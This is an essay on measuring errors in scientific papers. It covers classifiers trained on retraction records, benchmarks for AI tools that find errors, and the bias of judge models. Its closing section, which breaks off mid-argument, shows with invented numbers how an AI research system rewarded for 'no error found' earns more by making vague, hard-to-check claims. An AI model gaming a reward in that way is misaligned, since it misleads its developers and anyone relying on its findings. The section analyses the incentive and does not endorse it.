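| Duplicated images | Papers with Western blots, 1995–2014 (Bik and colleagues) | 3.8% | Duplicates missed by eye |
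| P-value error that changes significance | Psychology articles with readable results, 1985–2013 (Nuijten and colleagues) | 12.9% | Results in tables |
| Any inconsistent p-value | The same articles | 49.6% | Some false reports |
| False patient data | Trials submitted to Anaesthesia, 2019–2020 (Carlisle) | 29% | One editor's judgment |
| Any objective mistake, mostly minor | Machine-learning papers, 2018–2025 (Bianchi and colleagues) | About 6.5 per paper | Recall on real mistakes |

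## Classifiers trained on retraction records

An audit takes a lot of work and usually covers one kind of error at a time. Several groups have tried a less laborious approach: training a classifier on retracted papers and using it to find similar ones. Editors could use such a classifier to screen manuscripts before peer review, or to search millions of published papers for unreported problems. But its training labels come from correction records, so it also learns whatever determined which papers got into those records.

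### How to build one

Researchers usually take their positive examples from the retracted papers in the Retraction Watch Database, using either every retraction or only those with a particular stated reason. For negative examples, they use unflagged papers and label them as sound. They often match these to the retracted papers, for example by journal and year, so that the classifier can't succeed just by learning which journals retract the most.

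Next the researchers choose features, such as the words of the title and abstract, the authors' institutions or the number of citations. They delete giveaways like the word "retracted" in a title, then train the classifier on most of the papers and test it on the rest.

The classifier learns to predict which papers get flagged, so a feature can raise a paper's score either because papers with that feature contain more errors or because people check them more closely. Suppose 5% of papers on each of two topics are fabricated, and journals have retracted 20% of the fabricated papers on one topic and 2% on the other. The topic then predicts retraction very well, although it is useless for predicting fabrication.

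Many researchers also train on equal numbers of retracted and unretracted papers, which inflates the scores. If journals have retracted 0.2% of papers, the odds that a random paper has been retracted are 1 to 499, but in a balanced dataset they are 1 to 1. A score of 50% therefore corresponds to the average 0.2% chance of retraction, and a score of 90% to about 1.8%.

### Comparing papers from the same journal and year

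In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) built a balanced dataset of 9,028 papers published between 2000 and 2020. For each retracted paper, they randomly picked an unretracted one from the same journal and year. They left out journals with fewer than five retractions, and they left out conference papers because of IEEE's mass retractions. The features were the title, abstract, topic, publication year, citation count, first author and first author's country.

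They trained eight conventional classifiers and six language models. The best, a version of Llama 3.2, classified 68.2% of the test papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 68.9% of the retracted papers but also classed 32.6% of the others as retracted. If it performed equally well on 100,000 ordinary papers, 200 of them retracted, it would flag about 138 of the retracted papers and 32,500 others. Only 0.4% of the flagged papers would be retracted, about twice the share in a random sample.

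GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models that were not trained on the dataset, classified none of the test papers as retracted. A version of Gemma 2 tuned to follow instructions caught 96.3% of the retracted papers, but only because it classified nearly every paper as retracted.

Fletcher and Stevenson removed features one at a time and retrained the conventional classifiers to see which features mattered. Average accuracy was lowest without the publication year, at 0.641, so they call the year the most important feature. They suggest that the classifiers had learned how retractions rose over the two decades. This is puzzling because they had picked the unretracted papers from the same years, so the number of those papers should have risen just as fast. The year might still help in combination with another feature, since ten citations mean something different for a paper from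 2019 than for one from 2001.

More likely, no single feature mattered much. The eight classifiers averaged about 0.645 with all features. Removing the year lowered that average by less than half a percentage point, and removing the abstract raised it slightly, to 0.655.

An editor would also not have the citation counts used as a feature. Fletcher and Stevenson collected them in July 2024, years after most of the papers appeared, and a retraction can itself change how often people cite a paper.

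The labels also depend on the database. OpenAlex did not mark 7.54% of the retracted papers in Retraction Watch as retracted, so Fletcher and Stevenson accepted a paper as unretracted only if neither source listed it as retracted. Someone who relied on OpenAlex alone would miss about one in thirteen of these retracted papers and might use some of them as examples of sound papers.

### Adding the reputation of authors and journals

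*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model more information about each biomedical paper: its title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, plus reputation ratings. The author ratings are based on the h-index, the affiliation ratings on an institution's average citations, and the journal ratings on impact factor rankings. Missing ratings appear as "null". Chen and colleagues kept these entries because missing ratings generally indicated a weaker paper and including them improved the predictions.

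The model also generates an argument for each label it predicts. To create the training data, the researchers gave a larger model each paper's abstract, metadata and retraction status, and prompted it to argue for that status, making a firm case for retraction if the paper had been retracted. They then trained Llama 3.1 to produce both the label and the argument. Apart from the label, the larger model had only the abstract and metadata, so its arguments may be unrelated to the journal's reason for retracting the paper.

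The benchmark contains 12,192 PubMed articles from 2000 to 2025. The test sets contain 500 articles on various diseases and nearly 1,200 on four cancers absent from the training set. Chen and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pub-Guard-LLM averaged 76.2 out of 100, and the best alternative averaged 66.9.

F1 depends heavily on how common retractions are, and journals had retracted between 22% and 39% of the articles in these test sets. A program that called every article retracted would average an F1 of about 47. In the ordinary literature, where 0.2% of articles are retracted, the same program would score 0.4. Pub-Guard-LLM would probably also score much lower there than on the test sets.

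Without the reputation ratings, the model's average fell from 76.2 to 66.5, about level with the best rival, so the ratings seem to account for its lead. The 66.5 doesn't measure what the text alone can predict, because the model could still see the author, institution and journal names. The comparison also removes all the ratings at once, so it can't show how much affiliation contributes.

Another test suggests that the journal affects the model's predictions more than the affiliation does. Chen and colleagues compared predictions for papers with similar titles and abstracts whose journals, affiliations or authors differed in reputation. They detected bias involving low-ranked journals for 46.1% of 2,192 papers, low-rated affiliations for 12.9% and low-rated authors for 7.6%. Low-ranked journals may publish more bad papers, so a difference in predictions isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers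 can't check this with the benchmark, because its labels only show which papers journals retracted.

Three clinicians reviewed some of the explanations. One objected that it was unfair to discredit authors for a low h-index, because everyone has to start somewhere.

### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

A classifier is more likely to work if its positive examples share something besides having been retracted. Paper mills seem to write manuscripts from templates, so their abstracts may share phrases. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise such text. The model scores each sentence of the title and abstract separately and averages the scores.

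Their positives were 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch attributes to paper mills. They wanted controls that were very unlikely to come from a mill, so they did not sample ordinary cancer papers:

| Share of the 2,202 controls | Where they came from |
|---|---|
| 33% | Random cancer papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway |
| 33% | Random papers from four leading journals (The EMBO Journal, Cell, Molecular Cell and Cancer Cell), leaving out those from China, Taiwan and the three Nordic countries |
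| 28% | 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan |
| 5% | 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals |

Retraction Watch lists no paper-mill retractions for the three Nordic countries and only one in cancer research for Taiwan. The researchers included the Taiwanese and Chinese papers so that the model would not just learn how Chinese authors write English. In June 2025 they looked up every control on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. The remaining controls had no reported problems there, but nobody verified that the research was genuine. Scancar and colleagues describe the controls as proxies for good research.

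They tested the model on papers they had held back and on an external set whose positives came from lists that image experts had compiled. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of paper-mill papers that the model flags. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it does not flag.

| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back papers | 87% (239 of 276) | 96% (263 of 275) | 91% |
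| External papers | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) | 99% (3,073 of 3,100) | 93% |

The model caught 87% of the mill papers, and its accuracy on mill papers and controls together was 91%. A press release from QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of the researchers works, mistakenly gives 91% as the share of suspicious papers the model correctly identified.

The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to a peak of over 16% in 2022, according to QUT. The model flagged 36% of papers from China and 2% of papers from the United States.

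An alert only means that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Still, the alerts seem to be related to real problems. The model flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable DNA sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those problems. The rise in alerts over time is harder to interpret because most of the training positives were published between 2013 and 2023, so the model may miss papers that used older mills' templates.

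### What share of the alerts are right

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common paper-mill papers are. If their prevalence is *p*,

share of alerts that are right = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

Take 10,000 papers, 1% of them from mills. The model catches 87 of the 100 mill papers. With a specificity of 96%, it also raises 396 false alarms among the 9,900 genuine papers, so only 18% of its alerts are right. The result is very different if mill papers are common or the specificity is 99%:

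| Prevalence | Specificity 96% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 47% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |
| 16% | 81% | 94% |

Scancar and colleagues give a figure of about 70% for a prevalence of 10%, which matches the lower specificity.

The 1% and 16% from the screen are shares of papers with alerts, not prevalences. At a specificity of 96%, the model would have raised alerts on at least 4% of the papers from the early 2000s even if no mills had existed. It raised them on about 1%, so its specificity on those papers must have been around 99% or higher. If it was exactly 99%, all of those alerts could be false. For 2022, when the alert rate was 16%, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives a prevalence of about 14% if the specificity was 96% and about 17% if it was 99%.

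### Specificity without confirmed controls

If nobody has confirmed that the control papers are genuine, the measured specificity can be too low or too high. It is too low if some controls are undetected mill papers, because correctly flagging one counts as a false alarm. If 3.5% of the controls came from mills and the model caught 87% of those, a true specificity of 99% would be measured as 96%.

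The published specificity is probably too high for ordinary cancer papers. Scancar and colleagues chose their controls to keep mill papers out, and those controls are likely easier to tell from mill papers than ordinary research is. For example, a routine study of one gene in gastric cancer, from a hospital in China, probably resembles a mill paper much more than an article in Cell does.

The difference between the two test sets supports this. The external controls came only from the Nordic countries and the four journals, while nearly a third of the original controls were the Taiwanese and Chinese papers. There were 27 false alarms among the 3,100 external controls and 12 among the 275 held-back original controls, a gap too large to be due to chance. If the Nordic and four-journal papers drew false alarms at the same rate in both sets, about ten of the 12 came from the roughly 88 Taiwanese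 and Chinese papers, a rate of around 12%. This is a rough inference from very few papers. The rate for ordinary Chinese papers could be higher still, because the ones tested were highly cited or in elite journals.

The estimate for China depends considerably on the model's false alarm rate. If the model wrongly flags 1% of genuine Chinese papers, a flag rate of 36% implies that 41% of Chinese cancer papers come from paper mills. If it wrongly flags 12%, the estimate drops to 32%.

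We can't tell from the mill papers that the model missed whether it is too hard on Chinese authors. Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from these papers because first authors in China wrote 90% of them but only 47% of all the validation papers. But half of the validation papers were controls, and few of those came from China. If at most 5% of the controls did, then between 89% and 94% of the mill papers had first authors in China. We would therefore expect a figure of about 90% among the misses if the model missed Chinese and other mill papers at the same rate. To find out whether it is unfair, someone would have to test the model on ordinary, genuine papers from China.

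Fletcher and Stevenson took their unretracted papers from the same journals as the retracted ones, so the unretracted papers aren't unusually easy to classify, but some probably have undetected errors. The best model correctly classified 67.4% of the unretracted papers (its specificity). If 10% of them should have been retracted, and the model flagged those as often as it flagged the retracted ones, its true specificity would be about 71%.

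### When alerts produce the next training set

QUT reports that the team plans to improve the cancer model as more confirmed paper-mill cases become available. If publishers use the model's alerts to decide which papers to investigate, the model will influence which cases get confirmed, and therefore the training data for its next version.

Suppose two countries each have 10,000 papers, 500 of them from paper mills. Journals have retracted 50 in country A and 10 in country B. Publishers can investigate 100 papers a year, and half of those they investigate in either country turn out to come from mills. If they divide the investigations in proportion to past retractions, they will retract about 42 more papers in A and 8 in B. The totals will be 92 and 18, so A will still appear to have about five times as many mill papers. If they instead start with the papers the classifier scores highest,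 and these are all from A, they will retract 50 more papers there and none in B, and A will appear to have ten times as many.

Careful human review wouldn't stop the loop, because every retraction in this example is correct. Review would protect individual authors from false accusations, but B would still appear to have fewer mill papers in the records. An investigation that clears a paper usually leaves no public record, so the next version of the model wouldn't learn from the current version's false alarms.

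Nobody has shown that this is happening with the cancer model. Three journals are piloting it on submitted manuscripts, and people make the final decisions. A rejected manuscript doesn't become a retraction. The risk would come from using the alerts to choose which published papers to investigate.

Researchers in closely watched countries and fields would suffer most of the harm. The model flags 22% of gastric cancer papers, for example, so honest authors in that field could face more questions and delays. Mills with other customers or templates might escape detection. Scancar and colleagues mention a Russian mill that sold papers to scholars in at least 39 countries. A model trained mainly on retracted Chinese papers may miss such a mill's papers.

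Publishers could weaken the loop by also investigating some randomly chosen papers. This takes a lot of work, because in the example they would need to investigate about 20 such papers to find one from a mill.

### Training without treating every unflagged paper as sound

Ordinary training penalises a classifier for every alert on an unflagged paper, even if the alert is right. Positive-unlabeled training tries to correct for this. A widely used version is nnPU, short for non-negative positive-unlabeled learning, which the computer scientist Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues introduced in 2017. In terms of simple counts, it estimates false alarms as

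false alarms as a share of all papers = alert rate − *p* × sensitivity

Here *p* is the base error rate. The second term is the share of all papers that have an error and get an alert. In practice, nnPU applies the same subtraction to a smoother measure of the classifier's error than counts.

The share of the cancer screen's alerts that are false depends on how many cancer papers come from mills. The screen flagged 9.87% of papers and had a sensitivity of 87%. If 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 1.2% of all papers screened are false alarms, or 12% of the alerts. Scancar and colleagues also cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine as a whole come from mills, though they think cancer research is worse affected. If 3% were right for cancer too, 7.3% of all papers screened would be false alarms, or 74% of the alerts.

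With *p* at 15%, the formula gives −3.2%, which is impossible. A flexible model can also push the estimate below zero during training by memorising the flagged papers. nnPU replaces such negative values with zero, which limits this overfitting.

Non-negative positive-unlabelled learning (nnPU) needs the base error rate, which correction records can't supply. It also assumes that the retracted papers are a random sample of all the faulty ones (selected completely at random, or SCAR), so that undetected paper-mill papers resemble the retracted ones. If investigators have mostly caught mills that serve Chinese hospitals, nnPU will learn to recognise mainly papers from those mills. Weighting each retracted paper by its probability of detection, as selected-at-random (SAR) methods do, would help only if someone knew those probabilities.

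### Better negatives, fewer features and later tests

Auditing the controls would address the problem with them more directly. Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more diverse set of Chinese papers. Auditors could pick ordinary papers at random and ask their authors for raw data and laboratory records. With 300 papers from China confirmed as genuine, they could measure a false-alarm rate of 12% to within about 4 percentage points. But some honest authors will have lost their records or won't reply, and a skilled forger can fabricate records too. The papers that pass may therefore be better documented than most genuine research, and a few may still be fake.

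Another option is to remove features that mainly reflect scrutiny or reputation. This usually lowers the score, as it did for Pub-Guard-LLM, but the benchmark measures how well a model predicts which papers journals retracted. A model that doesn't use reputation could get a lower F1 and still be better at finding errors that nobody has noticed, though only an audit would show whether it is.

Other features can still reveal one that has been removed. The cancer model is not given an author's country, yet it flags 36% of Chinese papers and 2% of American ones, because topics and phrasing differ between countries as well as between mills and genuine laboratories. Chen and colleagues kept the reputation ratings but trained the model on extra copies of papers with one rating reversed, so that it would learn to ignore that rating. Detected bias cases fell from 1,489 to 1,070, but average F1 also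 fell, from 76.2 to 69.0. Bias involving low-ranked journals became much less common, but bias involving low-rated authors increased.

Researchers can also test a classifier on later retractions. For example, they could train it on retractions up to the end of 2021, score the papers that were unflagged then, and check which ones journals later retracted. This is closer to real use than a random split, which can put papers from the same mill in both the training and the test set. Scancar and colleagues split their data by paper, so some of the 87% sensitivity on held-back papers may come from recognising mills whose papers were also in the training set. Sensitivity was also 87% on the external set, which is encouraging, but some of those papers could have come from the same mills too.

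Later retractions come from the same uneven scrutiny as earlier ones, so a classifier that has learned only which papers investigators tend to check may predict them well. If publishers have been investigating the papers it flags, it will also have helped cause the retractions that seem to confirm its predictions. A fairer test would be for publishers to investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged papers, using investigators who don't know which are which.

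## Scoring AI tools that look for errors in papers

A retraction classifier gives each paper a single score, whereas AI checkers like the one Bianchi and colleagues built list specific mistakes that a person can check. To measure how well such a tool works, researchers need to know which errors the test papers contain. They can use correction records, but if those records miss most errors, a good tool will score badly because many of the real errors it finds will be counted as false alarms.

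### Six errors, one on record

Suppose a paper contains six errors, and its authors have published a correction for one of them. A tool finds three of the six and also makes one false report. Its true precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its true recall is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

Now suppose a researcher scores the tool using only the published correction. If the recorded error is no easier or harder to find than the rest, there is an even chance that it is one of the three the tool found. If it is, one of the tool's four reports matches the record and the scored precision is 25%; otherwise it is zero. Over many such papers, the average is 12.5%, a sixth of the true precision. A tool that reported all six errors and nothing else would still score only 16.7%.

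Recall is measured more accurately. The tool finds half of all errors, so over many such papers it also finds half of the recorded ones, and its scored recall is correctly 50%. But if authors mostly correct glaring errors and the tool catches 80% of those, its scored recall will be about 80%, although it still finds only half of all errors.

### What a correction needs to know

Jain and colleagues worked out how to recover a classifier's true performance from positive-unlabeled data. To apply their result to an error-finding tool, divide the papers into short passages. Then

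precision = share of passages with an error × recall / share of passages the tool reports

If the paper in the example has 100 passages and each of its six errors is in a different one, the precision is 6% × 50% / 4% = 75%. The researcher can count the reports and estimate recall from the recorded errors, but can't get the base error rate, the share of passages with an error, from correction records. Someone who thought the paper had three errors instead of six would calculate a precision of 37.5%.

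The answer key can also contain false entries, such as a PubPeer complaint that was mistaken. Write *a* for the share of all passages with an error, *b* for the share of the key's entries that are real errors, *g* for the share of those entries that the tool reports, and *h* for the share of all passages that it reports. Then

recall = ((1 − *a*)*g* − (1 − *b*)*h*) / (*b* − *a*)

If 10% of the entries are false, the tool in the example will report about 45% of the entries, and the formula converts that figure back to 50%.

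Both formulas assume that the real errors in the key are a random sample of all errors (SCAR). If the tool catches 80% of recorded errors but half of all errors, the first formula gives a precision of 120%, which shows that something is wrong. If recorded errors are unusually hard to catch and the tool finds only 20% of them, the formula gives 30%, which looks plausible.

An incomplete answer key can still rank tools correctly if it contains the same share of the real errors each tool finds, because every tool's measured precision is then too low by the same factor. But different tools are often good at finding different kinds of error, so the key may include a larger share of one tool's finds than another's.

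### Acknowledged errors as the full answer key

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a benchmark of errors in research papers. They started with withdrawn arXiv manuscripts and PubPeer comments, then used GPT-4o to keep only complaints that pointed to a specific place in the paper and that a reader could verify without outside data or code. They excluded papers from before 2024, which the models were more likely to have seen in training. From the remaining 273 candidates, they selected errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, and people checked that each one was visible in the archived PDF.

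The result was 83 papers in ten fields, with 91 errors. Of these, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures, 18 were mismatched data and nine were of other kinds. Authors had published corrections for 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

Each model received a paper's text and images and had to report the errors and their locations. A report counted as correct only if it gave the location of a listed error and GPT-4.1 classified it as describing the same problem. All other reports counted as false. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1% and a precision of 3.1%. Both models date from spring 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current tools.

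The scores imply that o3 made about 3.8 reports per paper, while the key lists 1.1 errors per paper. With that many reports, o3's scored precision would have been 29% even if it had found all 91 errors.

Son and colleagues defend the scoring by saying that models are "highly unlikely" to find real errors outside the list. They base this on case studies in which specialists read o3's and Gemini's reports on two mathematics papers and two materials science papers. The specialists confirmed only one unlisted error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram. In an appendix, however, Son and colleagues acknowledge that the list may omit some true errors, including smaller ones unrelated to the main problem, and recommend that experts review the models' reports.

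The case studies are good evidence that most of o3's reports were wrong, but they don't show that its true precision was close to 6.1%. They cover at least two dozen reports, and one real error among 24 is compatible with a rate of up to about 20%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If 20% of o3's unmatched reports were real errors, its precision would be about 25%, four times its score. The uncertainty is even larger because the reports come from only four papers.

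SPOT's ranking of the models also depends on which errors are in its answer key. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Son and colleagues removed some duplicated figures from the benchmark because there were so many. If they had kept them all, o3's lead would have been smaller.

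### Planted errors

Planting errors lets researchers measure recall without any correction record, but the result depends on how hard they made the errors to find.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. Their benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. The tools they tested could list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time and ranking it first 9.0% of the time.

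Xi and colleagues deliberately selected errors that were hard to find. They asked each model to look for the errors it had written, and they discarded any that it found. An earlier filter had already removed most of the easy errors, but GPT-5 still found about half of its remaining ones at this step. Only 468 of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote survived the whole process, so the 39.1% is recall on unusually difficult errors. A few of the planted errors were also not really errors. Human reviewers accepted 110 of a sample of 118, so GPT-5's recall on valid errors could be as high as about 42%.

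Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught his first set too easily, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting information that a reader would need. He then tested eleven systems between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. With 100 errors, chance could move these scores by about nine points either way.

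Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. Their best result, again with GPT-5.5, was almost the same at 71.6%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Litvak could have made his errors easier or harder to find.

In that test, GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAIReview, a program that gives the model one passage at a time along with a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. When given the whole paper in a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught only 59.8% of the errors. A score therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

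The highest scores come from a clinical study that a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted in October 2026. The team tested 15 models on the manuscripts from the 2008 trial in which 607 BMJ reviewers had looked for planted errors, and on randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), the newer trials were meant to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 manuscripts and up to 99% in 58 of the newer trials, according to a Polish report, GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*

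The team puts the human reviewers' average at 27%, slightly below the original figures. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who also worked on *FLAWS*, points out in GeekWeek that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because reviewers may have stopped early, whereas a language model keeps searching.

| Test | Papers | Best single system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5 (2025) | 39.1% |
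| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview (2026) | 71.6% |
| Rust's team | Clinical manuscripts from 2008 | Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 96% |
| Rust's team | Clinical trials from 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 99% |

The table can't show how much the models improved, because the errors differ as well as the models. Missing ethics approval and biased assignment of patients to treatments are standard items on reviewers' checklists, unlike a claim that GPT-5 skilfully rewrote and then failed to find.

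All of these figures also measure recall, which a tool can raise just by reporting more errors. A tool that reported all 14 types of error in every clinical trial would have a recall of 100%. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 reports on the ten papers. If it reported each of the 71 planted errors at most once, at least 441 reports were about something else. Some of these may describe real errors that were in the papers before Litvak altered them, but he didn't check.

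### Errors that every tool misses

Combining several tools raises recall. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran inside OpenAIReview together caught 83.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best one alone. Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught only 57 of the errors in Litvak's test, but adding it to the best model raised the total more than adding any other system did.

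The pooled results show that the errors the models miss overlap strongly, although Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated in what they catch. If the six models in OpenAIReview had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 99% of them instead of 83.3%. With independent misses, Litvak's eleven systems together would have missed almost no errors instead of seven.

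All seven of those errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system flagged the missing statements. To catch an omission, a tool has to check the paper against what it should have contained, whereas a wrong number may contradict something else in the paper.

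Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of error is in real papers with a form of inverse-propensity weighting, based on recall for that type. He recognises that this method fails for types that no tool can catch.

### AI models as judges

Most of these tests used AI models to decide whether a report matched a known error. That can work well if the answer key contains the exact altered text. Xi and colleagues combined a text comparison with an AI judge, and the combined method's judgments matched those of human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

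Matching a tool's report to a known error is harder when the answer key is an author's brief note. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 manuscripts that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then judged whether any of these matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal. On the same o3 reports, Gemini found a match in 80.4% of papers and o3 in 50.2%. In one case, a report described a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors had mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

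Zhang and Abernethy also asked the judges to decide whether each reported problem was real, whether or not the authors had mentioned it. This avoids counting every unlisted error as false, but the resulting precision depends heavily on the judge:

| Model that made the reports | Precision, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Precision, judged by o3 | Precision if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
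| o3 | 55.0% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1% | 47.5% | 36.4% |

The Gemini judge scored Gemini's own reports well above the others, while the o3 judge scored Claude's highest. Zhang and Abernethy required both judges to agree, which guards against one lenient judge but not against both accepting the same false report. They had no human verdicts to compare with, so the last column is best read as the share of reports that two models from 2025 accepted.

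A judge model may favour a tool from the same company, which is a particular concern here. Rust's team used Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as judges, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The judges didn't know which model had written each review and worked from a fixed answer key, so they had less room for favouritism than if they had been deciding whether unlisted errors were real. Having people check a sample of the judges' decisions would show whether the shared company affected the scores.

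### Experts and users as judges

Experts can measure precision without a list of known errors by checking each reported error against the paper. Bianchi and colleagues used this method to measure a precision of 83.2% for their GPT-5 checker.

SPOT's case studies show why the judge needs to know the field. In one materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. The specialist explained that the lower figure was the acid's concentration in the final mixture and the higher one was its concentration before mixing. Someone who only compared the numbers could easily have accepted o3's report.

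Expert review is also slow. Litvak's eleven systems produced 3,641 reports on ten papers. Many are probably duplicates, but at ten minutes per report, an expert would need about 600 hours to check them all. Reviewing the reports also doesn't measure recall, the share of the papers' errors that the systems found.

User feedback is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users gave 1.44 positive votes for every negative one, so about 59% of votes were positive. This percentage doesn't measure the tool's precision, because users choose which comments to vote on. Their most common complaints were about false reports and trivial points, so some negative votes may have been for comments that were correct but trivial.

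Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require judging individual reports. They compared the number of comments on strong and weak papers, using citations, conference decisions and reviewers' scores as signs of quality. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker of two papers 83% of the time. A DeepSeek model that read each paper in a single prompt did so 80% of the time, although it made fewer than four comments per paper and caught only 31.0% of the planted errors. So a tool can usually make more comments on the weaker paper and still miss most errors.

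### Why 6.1% and 83.2% are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude from SPOT's 6.1% and Bianchi and colleagues' 83.2% that AI checkers improved enormously during 2025. But nearly everything else about the two tests differed too:

| | SPOT | GPT-5 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | o3 with one prompt | GPT-5, with a second instance removing reports it considered false |
| Papers | Ten fields, often with many figures | Machine learning |
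| What counted as an error | Problems serious enough for a correction or retraction | Any objective mistake, mostly minor |
| Who decided | A match with a list of acknowledged errors | People who read each report |

The answer key alone could account for most of the gap. Under SPOT's rule, Bianchi and colleagues would have counted a mistake as real only if the paper's authors had already acknowledged it. If authors had acknowledged, for example, five of the 263 mistakes that the researchers confirmed, the precision of the 316 reports would have been 1.6%.

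The same version of o3 had a precision of 6.1% in SPOT and 29.5% according to Zhang and Abernethy's two judges. Since the model was the same, the difference also suggests that the scoring matters, but the papers were different, so the scoring may not explain all of it.

### A test that combines the methods

No single method measures both precision and recall well, but researchers could combine three of them.

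To measure recall, testers would plant errors, including omissions, in papers like those the tool will check. They would report recall separately for each type of error, because an overall figure depends on the mix they chose. They would also need to plant new errors for each round of testing. Litvak published the errors he planted, which lets others check his work but, as he points out, makes those errors useless for future tests.

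To measure precision, the researchers would run the tool on unaltered papers and give experts a random sample of its reports, without revealing which tool made them. With 300 reports and a true precision of 75%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The researchers could mix in reports they know to be true or false to find out how often the experts are wrong.

The third step is to add every confirmed error to the answer key for the unaltered papers. Organisers of search-engine tests have long done something similar, because nobody can read millions of documents to find every one that is relevant to a query. They pool the top results from all the competing systems, have people judge the pool, and treat documents outside it as irrelevant.

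Go back to the paper with six errors, where only error 1 is on record. Tool A finds errors 2, 3 and 4 and makes one false report. Tool B finds errors 1 and 2 and also makes one false report. Experts confirm the real ones, so the pooled key contains errors 1 to 4:

| | Tool A: precision | Tool A: recall | Tool B: precision | Tool B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded error only | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
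| Pooled key | 75% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| All six errors | 75% | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Scoring against the recorded error alone makes tool B look far better. The pooled key gives the right precision for both tools and ranks them correctly, but it overstates their recall because it omits errors 5 and 6, which neither tool found.

Judging a random sample of reports is enough to estimate precision, but the pool would then lack errors that experts would have confirmed in the other reports. It is better to have experts judge every report on a random sample of papers. The pool also needs updating whenever someone tests a new tool. If tool C finds only errors 5 and 6, and neither is in the old pool, its precision against that pool is zero even though both reports are right.

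This procedure would still miss real errors that no tool reports, including those that can't be seen in the paper. It also wouldn't show whether the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. To test that, researchers would need papers that people have checked exhaustively, using the data and code, and such papers are rare.

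## Rewarding AI research for having no error found

AI systems now do research, running experiments and writing papers. The developers who train them want to reward correct work, but often they can't tell whether work is correct, only whether anyone has found an error in it. Suppose a system earns one point for each claim in which nobody has found an error by a fixed date, and nothing for the others.

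### Two ways to earn more

If there are no false flags, the chance of losing the point is the base error rate times the detection probability, so the average pay is 1 − *pd*. Here are two kinds of claim that the system could make, with invented numbers:

| | Checkable claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that someone finds an error, if there is one | 80% | 5% |
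| Chance of losing the point | 8% | 2.5% |
| Average pay | 0.920 | 0.975 |
| Share of paid claims that are wrong | 2.2% | 48.7% |

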